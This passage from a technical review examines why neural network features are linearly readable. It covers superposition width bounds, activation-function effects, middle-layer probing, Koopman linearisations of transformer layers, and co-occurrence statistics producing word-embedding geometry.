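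Overlap causes interference, because a readout for one feature also picks up others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share a single activation:

h = f₁ − f₂

A decoder can estimate f₁ as ReLU(h), which is h when h is positive and 0 otherwise, and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It is wrong only when both features are active. If p is 0.01, that happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the decoder explains 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains exactly half of that variance, no matter how rare the features are.

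The neurons in an MLP apply a nonlinear function like ReLU directly after their weight matrix, so they can use features that a linear probe reads poorly. The architecture favours features stored as directions, but it doesn't always require that a linear probe can read them accurately.

Nonlinear decoding also has limits. Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one is active with strength t, the readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and a ReLU removes the two false readings. But if all three are equally active, their vectors cancel, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one in which none is active.

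### How many features a linear readout allows

Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be for linear probes to recover m features when at most k are active at once. They require every probe to be accurate to within ε for every possible combination of active features. Suppose no two directions overlap by more than μ. The other active features can then disturb a reading by at most about kμ, so it is enough to make μ smaller than ε/k. Random directions achieve this with a width of about

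(4k²/ε²) ln m

For a million features, with five active at once and an error below 0.5, the formula gives about 5,500 dimensions. With 20 active at once, it gives about 88,000, far more than the roughly 4,000 dimensions of a typical language model.

Choosing the directions more carefully can't reduce the required width much. Garg and colleagues prove that the width must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(m/k), even when reading and writing directions differ. Their proof uses a table of how strongly each probe responds to each feature, which should have ones on the diagonal and small numbers elsewhere. The table's rank can't exceed the layer's width, and a low-rank table with ones on the diagonal must have large entries elsewhere. Applying this to every sufficiently large part of the table shows that if the layer is too narrow, some probe must pick up many other features at once. Adding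 a constant and a ReLU to the probes doesn't change the growth rate. The ReLU helped on average in the two-feature example because the features rarely coincided, but this bound covers the worst combination of features.

Networks may not need to handle the worst combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers random directions and a given set of active features, and allows a small probability δ of failure. Interference from different features is then as likely to cancel as to add up, so it grows like the square root of k. Without noise, the sufficient width is

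(2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

If 20 of a million features are active, random directions need about 3,100 dimensions to keep the error below 0.5 with a 1% chance of failure, and a language model can have that many. Directions in a trained network are not random, though. Vompa notes that features which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions that help in decoding them, but that an unusual combination, such as Christmas in July, might require low interference.

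These results remove one objection to the architectural explanation, since a linear format doesn't limit a layer to a few thousand features. But they don't explain why features would be linear. A nonlinear decoder needs only a width proportional to k log(m/k), even in the worst case, so pressure to save space would not by itself favor features that linear probes can read. That bias would have to come from the need to use features quickly.

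A layer could reach the limit of what it can compute long before it runs out of room to store the results in linear form. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit on networks that compute new yes-or-no features by combining pairs of old ones. If only a few features are active at once, storing a million of them takes a width on the order of ln(1,000,000), or about 14, ignoring constant factors. But a design with a few layers that can compute any chosen list of a million combinations needs a width on the order of 3,700.

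### Changing the activation function

The nonlinear parts of a network also shape its representations. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four random clusters of inputs into two classes, two clusters per class. Some networks used the activation function tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. Others used ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and rises without limit for positive ones.

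Both the ReLU and tanh networks made the trained classes linearly readable, as their linear output required. In the ReLU networks, linear probes also got better during training at separating the clusters in ways the task didn't require, but in the tanh networks the probes got worse at this because the hidden layer increasingly represented only the class.

The activation function affects what a neuron learns to represent because each input's contribution to a weight update is proportional to the function's slope at the neuron's weighted sum for that input. Suppose a neuron should respond to two clusters in the same class, and its weighted sums are currently 2 for the first and −0.5 for the second. A ReLU has slopes of 1 and 0 at these values, so the neuron learns only from the first cluster, which it already responds to, and specialises in it. The slopes for tanh are 0.07 and 0.79, so the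 second cluster has 11 times as much influence as the first, and the neuron's responses to the two clusters become more alike.

To check this, Alleman and colleagues capped the ReLU at 1, so it levelled off at both ends. The networks then behaved almost exactly like tanh networks, even though the function was asymmetric around zero. Shifting a ReLU to make it linear around zero had only a modest effect. The difference between tanh and ReLU varied in size but persisted in networks with five or ten hidden layers and in image classifiers including ResNet-18.

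The data, the labels and the loss were the same for both activation functions, so the structure of the world can't explain the difference. The activation function mainly affected whether features that the task didn't need remained readable. For the classes the network was trained to predict, the direction separating them depended less on which clusters one compared with tanh than with ReLU, so the result doesn't mean that ReLU makes features linear and tanh doesn't.

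The activation function may also affect whether features form separate directions at all. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) compares functions that act on each activation separately, as ReLU and tanh do, with functions that treat every direction in activation space alike. Representations gathered into discrete clusters related to the axes in the first kind of network, but spread out smoothly, with no preferred directions, in the second. The difference appeared even in a layer before the activation function, so the function must have influenced what the network learned rather than changing those activations directly.

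### Why the middle layers look most linear

The existing mathematical arguments that the softmax output makes concepts linear apply only to the last layer. But Lee and colleagues find in their survey that researchers usually report the clearest linear features, and the most effective steering, in the middle of the network. One study of six behaviours, including refusal and flattery, got its best results at layer 15 of 28. Several of the nonlinear representations in the survey came from the last layer.

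Other measurements show a similar pattern. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), linear probes on six models were most accurate between 21 and 52% of the way through the network, and their accuracy fell by 0.07 to 0.12 towards the end. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that some intermediate layer beat the last one in nearly every task tested, by 2 to 16% on average. This was true of Mamba as well as two transformers, so the pattern doesn't require attention.

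The earliest layers do badly because they have not yet combined information from different words. *Where meaning lives* (2026) suggests that the decline at the end occurs because the final layers specialise in predicting tokens, which can make other information harder to read linearly without destroying it. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) similarly proposes that the first and last layers handle the details of a particular language, while the middle layers handle concepts. In multilingual models, representations of different languages grew more alike until about three-quarters of the way through the network, then diverged.

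*Layer by Layer* argues that middle layers do best because they have discarded low-level noise but not yet too much information. Lee and colleagues object that this explains why their representations are better in general, but not why they are more linear. Comparing linear and nonlinear probes would help to separate the two. If the performance of nonlinear probes drops as much as that of linear ones in the final layers, the network has discarded the information. If only the performance of linear probes drops, the network has changed the information's format.

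The architecture may also explain why the proofs and the experiments concern different features. In a middle layer, attention heads at later positions read the vectors at earlier positions through their value matrices. A review's sentiment may hardly affect the next word but matter a great deal 20 words later, so it has to stay available to those heads. After the last attention heads, only one MLP and the unembedding read the vector, and only the next token matters. On this account, the last layer must make token scores linear, while middle layers supply many other components that read linearly. Fewer layers also remain to act on a change made near the end, which is another reason steering would weaken there.

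Some features do not decline in later layers. *How Much is Left?* (2026) probed Qwen3-4B for the number of tokens it had left to write as it answered maths problems. The probe's error fell through the middle third of the network and then levelled off. This would be expected if later layers add little that interferes with the feature, because the residual stream keeps information unless a layer overwrites it.

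The modular division experiment changed only the final readout, so it can't show whether middle layers have linear representations because the components that read them are linear. A direct test would be to replace the value matrices and the MLPs' first matrices in the middle of a transformer with small nonlinear networks, train the model on the same text, and check whether linear probes still succeed on the layers that feed those networks.

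## Koopman analysis of a network's own layers

A direct test of the architectural explanation would replace some of a transformer's matrices with nonlinear networks. Several research groups have done the reverse and replaced a network's nonlinear layers with a matrix. They justify this with Koopman theory, treating the network itself as the system and each layer as a step. In the earlier sections, the system was whatever the network modelled, such as a pendulum, and each step was a step in time.

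### Depth as time

A layer's Koopman operator takes any observable of the activations to the same observable evaluated one layer later, and it is linear even if the layer isn't. Each layer has its own weights and therefore its own operator, unlike a pendulum, which obeys the same rule at every moment. An observable that one layer doubles may not be an eigenfunction of the next layer's operator. One set of eigenvalues can describe many layers only if those layers transform the activations in similar ways.

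In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) approximated DINOv2, a 12-layer vision transformer, by applying a few trained blocks repeatedly. Two blocks preserved 96% of its accuracy at classifying photographs, and three preserved 98%. DINOv2's layers fell into contiguous groups. Swapping layers within a group preserved accuracy, but swapping them between groups made the network fail. The repeated blocks were nonlinear, so this is evidence that neighbouring layers resemble one another, but not that they are linear.

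### From activations to a matrix

To build a linear stand-in for some of a trained network's layers, a researcher runs many inputs through the network and records each input's activations before and after those layers. The researcher then chooses observables and uses EDMD to fit a matrix that predicts their values after the layers from their values before. Finally, the researcher replaces the real activations with the matrix's predictions and runs the rest of the network as usual. The drop in accuracy measures what the replacement lost.

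The choice of observables can make this trivially easy. For a single number x,

ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.5|x|

The ReLU of x equals 0.5x + 0.5|x|. This output is never negative, so its absolute value equals the same sum. No functions besides x and |x| are therefore needed, and a matrix whose four entries are all 0.5 reproduces the ReLU exactly.

A neuron in an ordinary layer applies the ReLU to a weighted sum of the activations, so describing it linearly requires one extra observable, the absolute value of that sum. A layer with 500 neurons therefore always has an exact linear description with 500 nonlinear observables, but this description contains as much nonlinear computation as the layer itself. A linear replacement for the layer is informative only if it works with fewer or simpler observables.

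### Replacing layers in small classifiers

In *Extraction of nonlinearity in neural networks with Koopman operator*, Sugishita, Kinjo and Ohkubo (2024) replaced the nonlinear middle layers of trained classifiers with a single matrix. The classifiers remained accurate even after they heavily pruned the matrix.

Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2026), in *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*, used time-delayed copies as observables. In a physical system, past measurements can stand in for missing variables, as they did for the two connected masses. In a network, depth plays the role of time, so a delayed copy is the set of activations from an earlier layer. Using these copies, they replaced a layer of a handwritten-digit classifier with a matrix, and its accuracy fell from 97.2% to 95.8%. On a simpler task, sorting points in a plane into three regions,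 accuracy fell from 98.4% to 97.3%.

Aswani and colleagues argue from the eigenvalues of the fitted matrices and other evidence that delayed copies are highly effective observables. The matrix that replaces a layer also takes these copies as input, so their success doesn't show that the layer is close to linear in its raw activations.

A Koopman autoencoder learns the observables instead. In one set of experiments, an encoder turned the activations of a classifier's first layer into observables, a matrix advanced them, and a decoder turned the result into the activations of the second-to-last layer. This replacement classified 98.5% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.0% for the original network. When the researchers split the matrix into many small steps and decoded each one, the activations gradually gathered into fewer separate clusters. The same happens across the original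 network's layers, although the autoencoder was not trained on the layers in between.

The researchers also edited the matrix to send the 4s to the cluster of 9s, which reduced accuracy on 4s from 98.3% to zero without affecting the other digits. But this edit changed the stand-in, not the original network. Linearity is also a weak constraint here, because the matrix only has to map one layer to another. A large enough encoder could compute the later activations by itself, and the matrix would only need to copy them.

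Kimura and Ohkubo (2026), in *Extraction of linearized models from pre-trained networks via knowledge distillation*, point out that least squares is poorly suited to classification. If the correct digit scores 0.55 and the next-highest scores 0.45, small errors of 0.06 in opposite directions are enough to change the answer. They instead trained the matrix to match both the original network's output probabilities and the correct labels. This was consistently more accurate than least squares on images of digits and clothing.

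Their method no longer uses the hidden layers. It compresses each image, computes simple nonlinear functions of the compressed values and multiplies the results by a matrix to get class scores. Its success is evidence that a shallow model can do the task, but not that the original network's layers are simple.

### Why transformer layers look linear

Transformer layers look linear because each one adds an update to the residual stream. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) fitted the best linear map between neighbouring layers of several language models, and it accounted for about 99% of the variation in the later layer. But if each update were one-tenth as long as the resulting vector, copying the previous layer would leave a relative error of 0.1 and score 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, even if the update were completely nonlinear.

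Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the updates are small, and that linearity drops significantly when measured on the updates alone. Small nonlinear updates also accumulate across layers. If 32 layers each add an unrelated update one-tenth as long as the original vector, the sum of the updates is more than half as long as that vector (√32 × 0.1 ≈ 0.57).

Comparing the error with the size of the update avoids this problem. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using a separate matrix for each layer. In LLaMA-2-7B, the error was 0.45 times the size of the update in early layers and 0.72 times in late ones. Measured by squared size, the matrices captured about 80% of the early updates and 48% of the late ones. The paper uses the ratio mainly to flag unreliable fits, because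 a very small update can make it large even when the error is small.

The main aim was to predict which transformers would fail to train. The share of a network's eigenvalues with size close to 1, measured before training, ranked a failing run above a successful one 99.5% of the time. But 96% of the networks without normalisation layers failed and none of the others did, so whether a network had normalisation would have predicted failure almost as well.

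### One matrix for every layer

In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) tried to describe all of a model's layers with one matrix. They took 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and ran them through seven Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each subject, they fitted one matrix to all the transitions from one layer to the next. Their observables were the raw activations, compressed to the 100 strongest patterns.

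In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the matrix predicted each next layer with an average error of 18% of the vector's length. The fit was much worse near the input and output:

| Transition | Share of squared length explained |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings to layer 1 | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 0.48 |
| Layers 3 to 33 | about 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to layer 36 | 0.73 |

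The other six models showed the same pattern. But the matrix was only modestly better than copying the previous layer. On five subjects, its average error was 0.190, about 22% lower than the 0.245 for copying. Kayal and Dashti do not break this comparison down by layer. The four poorly fitted transitions in the table account for nearly half of the matrix's average error, so much of its advantage over copying could come from them rather than from the middle layers.

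They also tried nonlinear observables based on distances between activations, but these were a bad choice and gave an error of at least 0.64. Other nonlinear observables could still help, because a least-squares fit that uses the raw activations and some nonlinear functions must fit the same data at least as well as one that uses the raw activations alone.

Kayal and Dashti contrast their matrix with the more common local linearisation, which uses the slopes of a layer at one particular activation vector (its Jacobian). A ReLU, for example, has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best straight line has a slope of 0.5. The ReLU does not have this slope at any point, yet the line explains 80% of the variance in its output. A matrix fitted to many inputs can likewise describe a layer's average effect well but its effect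 on each input badly. Kayal and Dashti argue that the average better describes how a model handles a topic, but they did not test the two methods against each other.

*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports an experiment closer to local linearisation. Within a given context, a 32-dimensional linear model almost perfectly reproduced how strongly GPT-2-large's output responded to vectors added at each layer. The agreement improved with model size, whereas Kim and colleagues found that the relative errors of matrices fitted across many inputs grew with model size. The two results are compatible because a function can be nearly linear around each input but have different slopes around different inputs. The local result is more relevant to steering, which adds a vector to the activations for a particular text.

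Kayal and Dashti then took the 50 strongest eigenvectors of each subject's matrix as the subject's "fingerprint". When they split a subject's questions in half, the fingerprints of the two halves matched 97% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. A subject's nearest neighbour came from the same broad category, such as the humanities, 72% of the time, compared with 24% by chance. Econometrics and computer security were close to machine learning, which Kayal and Dashti suggest may reflect a shared kind of quantitative reasoning.

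The fingerprints may reflect where a subject's activations lie rather than how the layers change them. Each eigenvector is a weighted sum of the subject's activations. The category score was also 72% with all 100 eigenvectors, so selecting the strongest made no difference. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare the fingerprints with simpler summaries, such as a subject's average activations.

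### What linear layers imply about features and the world

If several successive layers together act exactly like an invertible matrix, a feature is linearly readable after those layers if and only if it was linearly readable before them. In Othello-GPT, for example, such layers would keep a disc's ownership linearly readable but could not make its colour linearly readable. Nearly linear middle layers could therefore help explain why features stay linearly readable from one layer to the next, but not how they became so.

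Linear layers don't imply linear coordinates in the world either. A network for the squaring system could copy x unchanged through ten layers and square it in an eleventh. The first ten layers would be exactly linear, but x does not evolve linearly in time. Conversely, a network for a mass on a spring could store the position and velocity, which evolve linearly, while using highly nonlinear layers to compute the spring's frequency.

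Eigenvalues measured along depth also differ in meaning from those measured over time. Jacobs and colleagues scaled each activation vector in a vision transformer to length 1 and fitted a matrix along depth. Most eigenvalues were slightly smaller than 1, and the closest to 1 belonged to the token that summarises the whole image. An eigenvalue near 1 here means successive layers barely change a component of the activations, not that anything in the photograph stays constant over time. To study the world's dynamics, an experimenter has to choose one layer and compare its activations at successive moments, as in the proposed test with the rolling ball.

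### Controls for the fit

A matrix may fit a trained network well only because residual layers make small changes, as they would without training. Fitting the same kind of matrix to an untrained copy of the network would test this. Existing evidence suggests that training does not create the simplicity. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that average linearity fell during pretraining in every model for which they had checkpoints, although later fine-tuning on specific tasks made the updates more linear. Jacobs and colleagues found that their repeated blocks reproduced untrained vision transformers better than trained ones, but those blocks were nonlinear. Kim and colleagues fitted matrices to both untrained transformers and LLaMA-2-7B, but the models differed in size, design and data.

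A second control would shuffle the pairs, matching each input's activations at one layer with a different input's activations at the next. Only what all the inputs have in common would then be predictable. This matters for Kayal and Dashti's scores, which measure error against the full length of the activation vector rather than against how much it varies between questions. If the part shared by all questions were ten times as long as the part that differs, a matrix that predicted only the shared part would still score 0.99.

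Kayal and Dashti did not test their fit against untrained networks or shuffled activations, and no one seems to have run a matched comparison of all three conditions. Such a comparison should score predictions of the updates rather than the full activations, on inputs not used for fitting. If a matrix predicted updates better in the trained network than in the untrained one, and did much worse on shuffled pairs, training would have made the layers' effect on individual inputs more linear.

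## Linear structure from the training objective and the statistics of text

Nearly linear layers can keep a feature linearly readable, but something must first make it so. A language model learns by raising the probability of the words that come next. Either this procedure or patterns in the text could alone lead the model to represent features as directions, even if nothing the text describes had linear coordinates.

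### Concepts as hidden switches

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified model of text in which yes-or-no concepts determine each word. For example, the concepts "royal" and "male" give the four words king, queen, man and woman. A context can determine some concepts and leave others open. "The ruler of the kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, so the next word is king or queen.

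The network gives each context a vector f and each word a vector g. The word's score is the dot product f·g, as in a transformer, where f would be the last layer's activations and g a row of the unembedding. Here training can move every vector freely, so the model leaves out everything before the last layer. The softmax implies that

ln[p(king)/p(queen)] = f·(g_king − g_queen)

The ratio of two words' probabilities, called the odds, therefore depends on the words only through the difference between their vectors.

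Suppose 60% of the people in the text are male, among both royals and non-royals. After "The visitor is a", which indicates neither gender nor royalty, "king" is 1.5 times as likely as "queen", and "man" is 1.5 times as likely as "woman". The vector differences king − queen and man − woman then both have a dot product of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 with the context's vector f. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the learned log-odds match like this in every context that leaves gender open, the two differences are parallel within the space spanned by those contexts' vectors.

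The condition is hard to meet. If 80% of royals are male but only 60% of other people are, the log-odds are 1.39 for king and queen and 0.41 for man and woman, so the theorem no longer applies. If men and women are equally common, the log-odds are zero and neither difference has a component in the space the theorem covers. Whatever separates king from queen after "She is a", the kind of context that matters most for gender, then lies outside that space.

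### What gradient descent adds

After "She is a", the probability of "king" should be zero. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training can always reduce the loss by lengthening the vectors. No vectors of finite length minimize the loss, and the direction in which they grow depends on gradient descent.

Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of training. Take two contexts with fixed vectors, f_he and f_she, and let Δ be the difference between the vectors for king and queen. Training reduces

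exp(−f_he·Δ) + exp(f_she·Δ)

The difference between man and woman has the same loss, with the same two context vectors. For losses of this kind, gradient descent is known to turn Δ towards the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin, wherever Δ starts. The differences for all male–female pairs therefore end up pointing in the same direction.

For example, let f_he = (1, 0) and f_she = (0, −1). The loss is then exp(−Δ₁) + exp(−Δ₂), and gradient descent with small steps gives

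Δ₁ at time t = ln(e^(Δ₁ at the start) + t)

and likewise for Δ₂. The smaller entry grows faster and catches up. If one pair starts at (3, 0) and the other at (0, 3), they are perpendicular. By t = 100 they have reached (4.79, 4.62) and (4.62, 4.79), which are almost parallel.

A further theorem covers the case where the context vectors are also trained, starting from perpendicular vectors of equal length. In this model, gradient descent aligns the difference between the two context vectors with the difference between the two word vectors, even though a network can keep these directions far apart. The context difference is the change in activations when gender changes, and the word difference is the direction the unembedding uses to read gender. Their alignment helps explain why a direction that reads a feature might also steer it.

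The theorems cover only the part of training that pushes probabilities towards zero. Jiang and colleagues argue that this part dominates the directions because it requires the longest vectors. They also conclude that linear representations are not specific to an architecture. But their argument relies on the dot product f·g, which is the linear output layer that the modular division experiment removed, so it is better described as an explanation based on the loss, the optimiser and the unembedding together.

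### Simulations and LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on data generated from three to seven concepts with random dependencies, so the log-odds generally didn't match. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For a given concept, the similarity averaged at least 0.97 among word differences, among context differences, and between the two. Linear structure also remained when they left out some contexts or words, and when they used the optimiser Adam.

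Real language gave weaker results. In LLaMA-2-7B, the differences between word pairs for the same concept were partly aligned, and those for different concepts were nearly perpendicular. The near-perpendicularity is weak evidence because, as Lee and colleagues point out, random vectors are also nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. A more specific test compared the model's activations for the same passages in French and Spanish. The average difference aligned better with differences between related word pairs than with those for unrelated concepts, as the theory predicts, but the cosine similarities were well below those in the simulations.

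### How directions align during training

Jiang and colleagues' theorems describe where training ends up if it continues forever. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives exact formulas for the whole course of training in a simple network and shows that the alignment is often imperfect.

The data contain red and blue squares and circles. A network represents shape as a consistent direction if the step from circle to square is the same for red objects as for blue ones. Let s be 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. The average activations for each of the four kinds of object can always be written as

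m + s a + c b + sc e

where m, a, b and e are vectors. The step from circle to square is 2(a + e) for red objects and 2(a − e) for blue ones. The vector e encodes the product of shape and colour, much as a disc's colour in Othello is the product of its owner and the player to move. If a and e are perpendicular, the cosine similarity of the two steps is

(1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = |e|²/|a|²

A perfectly consistent shape direction requires e to be zero.

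Yang and colleagues solve the case of a linear network with one hidden layer, trained to minimise squared error. They assume that the output weights are always the best ones for the current hidden layer, and that the components for shape, colour and their product are perpendicular in the inputs, the targets and the initial representation. Each component then grows independently. Write x and y for its strength in the inputs and targets, and λ for its strength in the hidden layer. Early in training λ grows at a rate proportional to λxy, and late in training at a rate proportional to xy/λ. The late rule makes λ proportional to √(xy), so the final ratio is

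ν = √(ν in the inputs × ν in the targets)

Suppose the shape steps for red and blue objects are perpendicular in the inputs, so ν is 1, and nearly parallel in the targets, where ν is 0.04. The final ν is 0.2, and the cosine similarity is 0.8/1.2 ≈ 0.67. Alignment is perfect only if the product component is missing from the inputs or the targets. Labels that give only the shape and the colour meet this condition. Next-word prediction may not, because the target is one word sampled from many possible ones.

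The early rule produces exponential growth, so if shape is stronger than the product in the data, a network with small initial weights learns shape first and reaches almost perfect alignment. Alignment falls later as the network learns the product component, but with very small initial weights this can take longer than any practical training run. Adding layers also increases alignment, provided the targets are more aligned than the inputs. With four hidden layers instead of one, the example's final similarity rises from 0.67 to 0.86, even though the network is still linear.

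Small ResNet image classifiers trained on pictures of coloured shapes followed these trends even though they violate most of the assumptions. Larger initial weights lowered the maximum alignment, deeper networks ended with higher alignment, and later layers were more aligned than earlier ones.

Yang and colleagues prove that in very wide two-layer networks, neither leaky ReLU nor a function shaped like tanh can strengthen a positive alignment, and both generally weaken it. With ReLU, the final alignment also depends more on the inputs and less on the targets, which is consistent with what Alleman and colleagues found when they compared ReLU with tanh.

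Yang and colleagues tested for this weakening in trained models by removing the activation function from the MLP just before the layer they measured. In the language model Gemma 4 E2B, this made the direction from a word to its translation more consistent for all 18 concepts tested. Probes trained on some word pairs then worked slightly better on others, by about one percentage point on average. The architecture's nonlinear parts therefore seem to make directions slightly less consistent, while the geometry of the inputs and targets largely determines how consistent they can become.

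### Word analogies from counts

Word embeddings are a simpler case, because they depend only on which words occur near each other. Programs such as word2vec give each word one fixed vector, and for many words

king − man + woman ≈ queen

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) credits Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg with connecting these vectors to a table of word counts in 2014. The table's entries are pointwise mutual information (PMI):

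PMI(i, j) = ln[P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j))]

where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur close together. PMI is zero if they meet as often as chance would predict. Training approximately finds vectors whose dot products match the table.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain the analogies with a model in which each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. For example, being royal might multiply a word's frequency near "prince", relative to chance, by 1.8, being non-royal by 0.8, being male by 1.5 and being female by 0.5. The relative frequency would then be 2.7 for king, 0.9 for queen, 1.2 for man and 0.4 for woman.

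The analogy holds exactly for the logarithms of these ratios, because adding and subtracting logarithms multiplies and divides the ratios, and 2.7 × 0.4/1.2 = 0.9. It fails for the ratios themselves, since 2.7 − 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.9. The same is true for every other neighbouring word, so the analogy holds for whole rows of the PMI table and for the vectors that reproduce them. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words, but nine dimensions are enough to reproduce the table.

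On Wikipedia, embeddings based on PMI solved more analogies than embeddings based on the raw ratios, as the model predicts. The model also explains an earlier finding that embeddings can still solve analogies after researchers delete every sentence in which the paired words occur together. King and queen each co-occur with thousands of other words, and those counts are enough to determine where their embeddings lie.

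*Analogies Explained* (2019) derives the same linear relationships from PMI, with explicit error terms that can be large. According to Lee and colleagues, one set of embeddings scored 75% on an early analogy test but below 30% on a broader one. Evidently, many relations between words are not even approximately independent attributes.

The independence in this model is a property of the text. Gender might affect the lives of kings and farmers very differently, but if it multiplies the word counts by the same factors for both, the embeddings will have a single gender direction. The logarithm comes from the learning method, and softmax language models also learn logarithms of probabilities, so the same counts could push their last layer towards the same geometry. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* extends the analysis to next-token prediction and finds that concepts emerge as principal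 components of the training data's statistics, which are the patterns that account for most of the variation.

### Relations that occur often

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the earlier example, in which language models represent the relation between countries and their capitals linearly, but not the relation between companies and their chief executives. To investigate the difference, Merullo and colleagues counted how often the two terms of each fact occur together in the training data.

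They studied 25 kinds of factual relation in OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a matrix and a constant that map the subject's activations in a middle layer, such as those for "France", to the final activations from which the model predicts "Paris". They then used the matrix to edit the subject's activations and measured how often this made the model give the answer for a different subject. They called a relation nearly perfectly linear if the edit succeeded more than 90% of the time.

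Relations consistently passed that mark once their terms had occurred together often enough, on average:

| Model | Co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

In the OLMo models, the success rate correlated with the number of co-occurrences (0.82) more strongly than with the frequency of either term alone. Merullo and colleagues tested eight stages of OLMo's training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Relations that were common enough by an early stage were usually linear at that stage, so the total length of training doesn't explain the pattern.

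A model can recall facts accurately without representing the relation linearly. OLMo-7B named the constellation of a star correctly 84% of the time, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. Each star appeared with its constellation just 21 times on average in the training data. The link between frequency and linearity is close enough that a statistical model could use measures of linearity to estimate how often a term appeared in the training data, to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time.

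These are correlations, and Lee and colleagues say it is still an open question whether frequency causes linearity and whether other factors contribute. Common relations may also be simpler or appear in more varied sentences. The test suggested earlier for data statistics could settle much of this. For example, it could compare two copies of a model trained on texts that differ only in how often they mention companies together with their chief executives.

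### Circles and curves from symmetry

Months and years are ordered, unlike two-valued attributes such as royalty. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the calendar. January and March, for example, co-occur about as often as June and August. This is a translation symmetry, because moving both months along by the same amount barely changes how often they co-occur.

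The four seasons give a small example. Suppose the PMI table has 1.5 for each season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and −0.5 for opposite ones. These vectors reproduce every entry:

```
winter   ( 1,  0,  0.71)
spring   ( 0,  1,  0.71)
summer   (−1,  0,  0.71)
autumn   ( 0, −1,  0.71)
```

The first two coordinates place the four seasons evenly around a circle, and the third is the same for all four. The dot product of winter and summer, for instance, is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, where the −1 comes from the first two coordinates and the 0.5 from the third.

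Any table with this symmetry has sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors. If the entries fall smoothly as months get further apart, the slowest wave is the strongest, and its sine and cosine form a circle, to which faster waves add smaller ripples. Years form an open curve because they have a beginning and an end. Places on a map form a curved sheet.

Linear probes can read a coordinate from such shapes because a weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for a single coordinate, the unexplained share of the variance falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of waves. In the earlier calculation, for example, ten harmonics of an angle let a probe explain 94% of the angle's variance. For positions on a map, the unexplained share falls more slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of waves.

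Karkada and colleagues measured the co-occurrence of 25,000 words in Wikipedia and used it to predict the shapes for months and for the years 1700 to 2020. The predictions matched both word embeddings and the activations of Gemma 2 2B. The match for US states was good but more qualitative, and one strong pattern in Gemma only separated states whose names take two tokens from the rest.

They also replaced the co-occurrence counts for every pair of months with the values expected by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Many words are seasonal, such as "ski", which occurs more with December than with August, and together these words determine the order of the months. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

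This theory and Koopman theory predict the same coordinates for the months of the year. Moving forward one month is a 30-degree rotation around a circle, so the cosine and sine of the month's angle evolve linearly. Finding this circle in a model therefore can't show which explanation is right.

The representation of years distinguishes the two explanations. The co-occurrence theory predicts that one coordinate is a sine of the year at one frequency, another is a cosine at a different frequency, and so on. Moving forward in time turns a sine into a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, and the predicted coordinates don't include that cosine. No fixed matrix can therefore map a finite number of these coordinates exactly to their later values, whereas the plain number of the year, together with a constant, would evolve linearly. Gemma's curve for years resembles the predicted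 one, which favours the co-occurrence explanation, although a finite set of these coordinates can still evolve linearly to a good approximation.

The curve of word embeddings for years has kinks at the world wars. Time passed at the same rate in 1943 as in 1953, but so many Wikipedia articles discuss the war years that the symmetry breaks down. Where word counts depart from the regularity of the calendar, the embeddings follow the word counts. The two usually match, since people write about skiing in December because of the weather. The yearly cycle therefore appears in word counts, and matching those counts with dot products turns it into a circle.

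### Agreement between models

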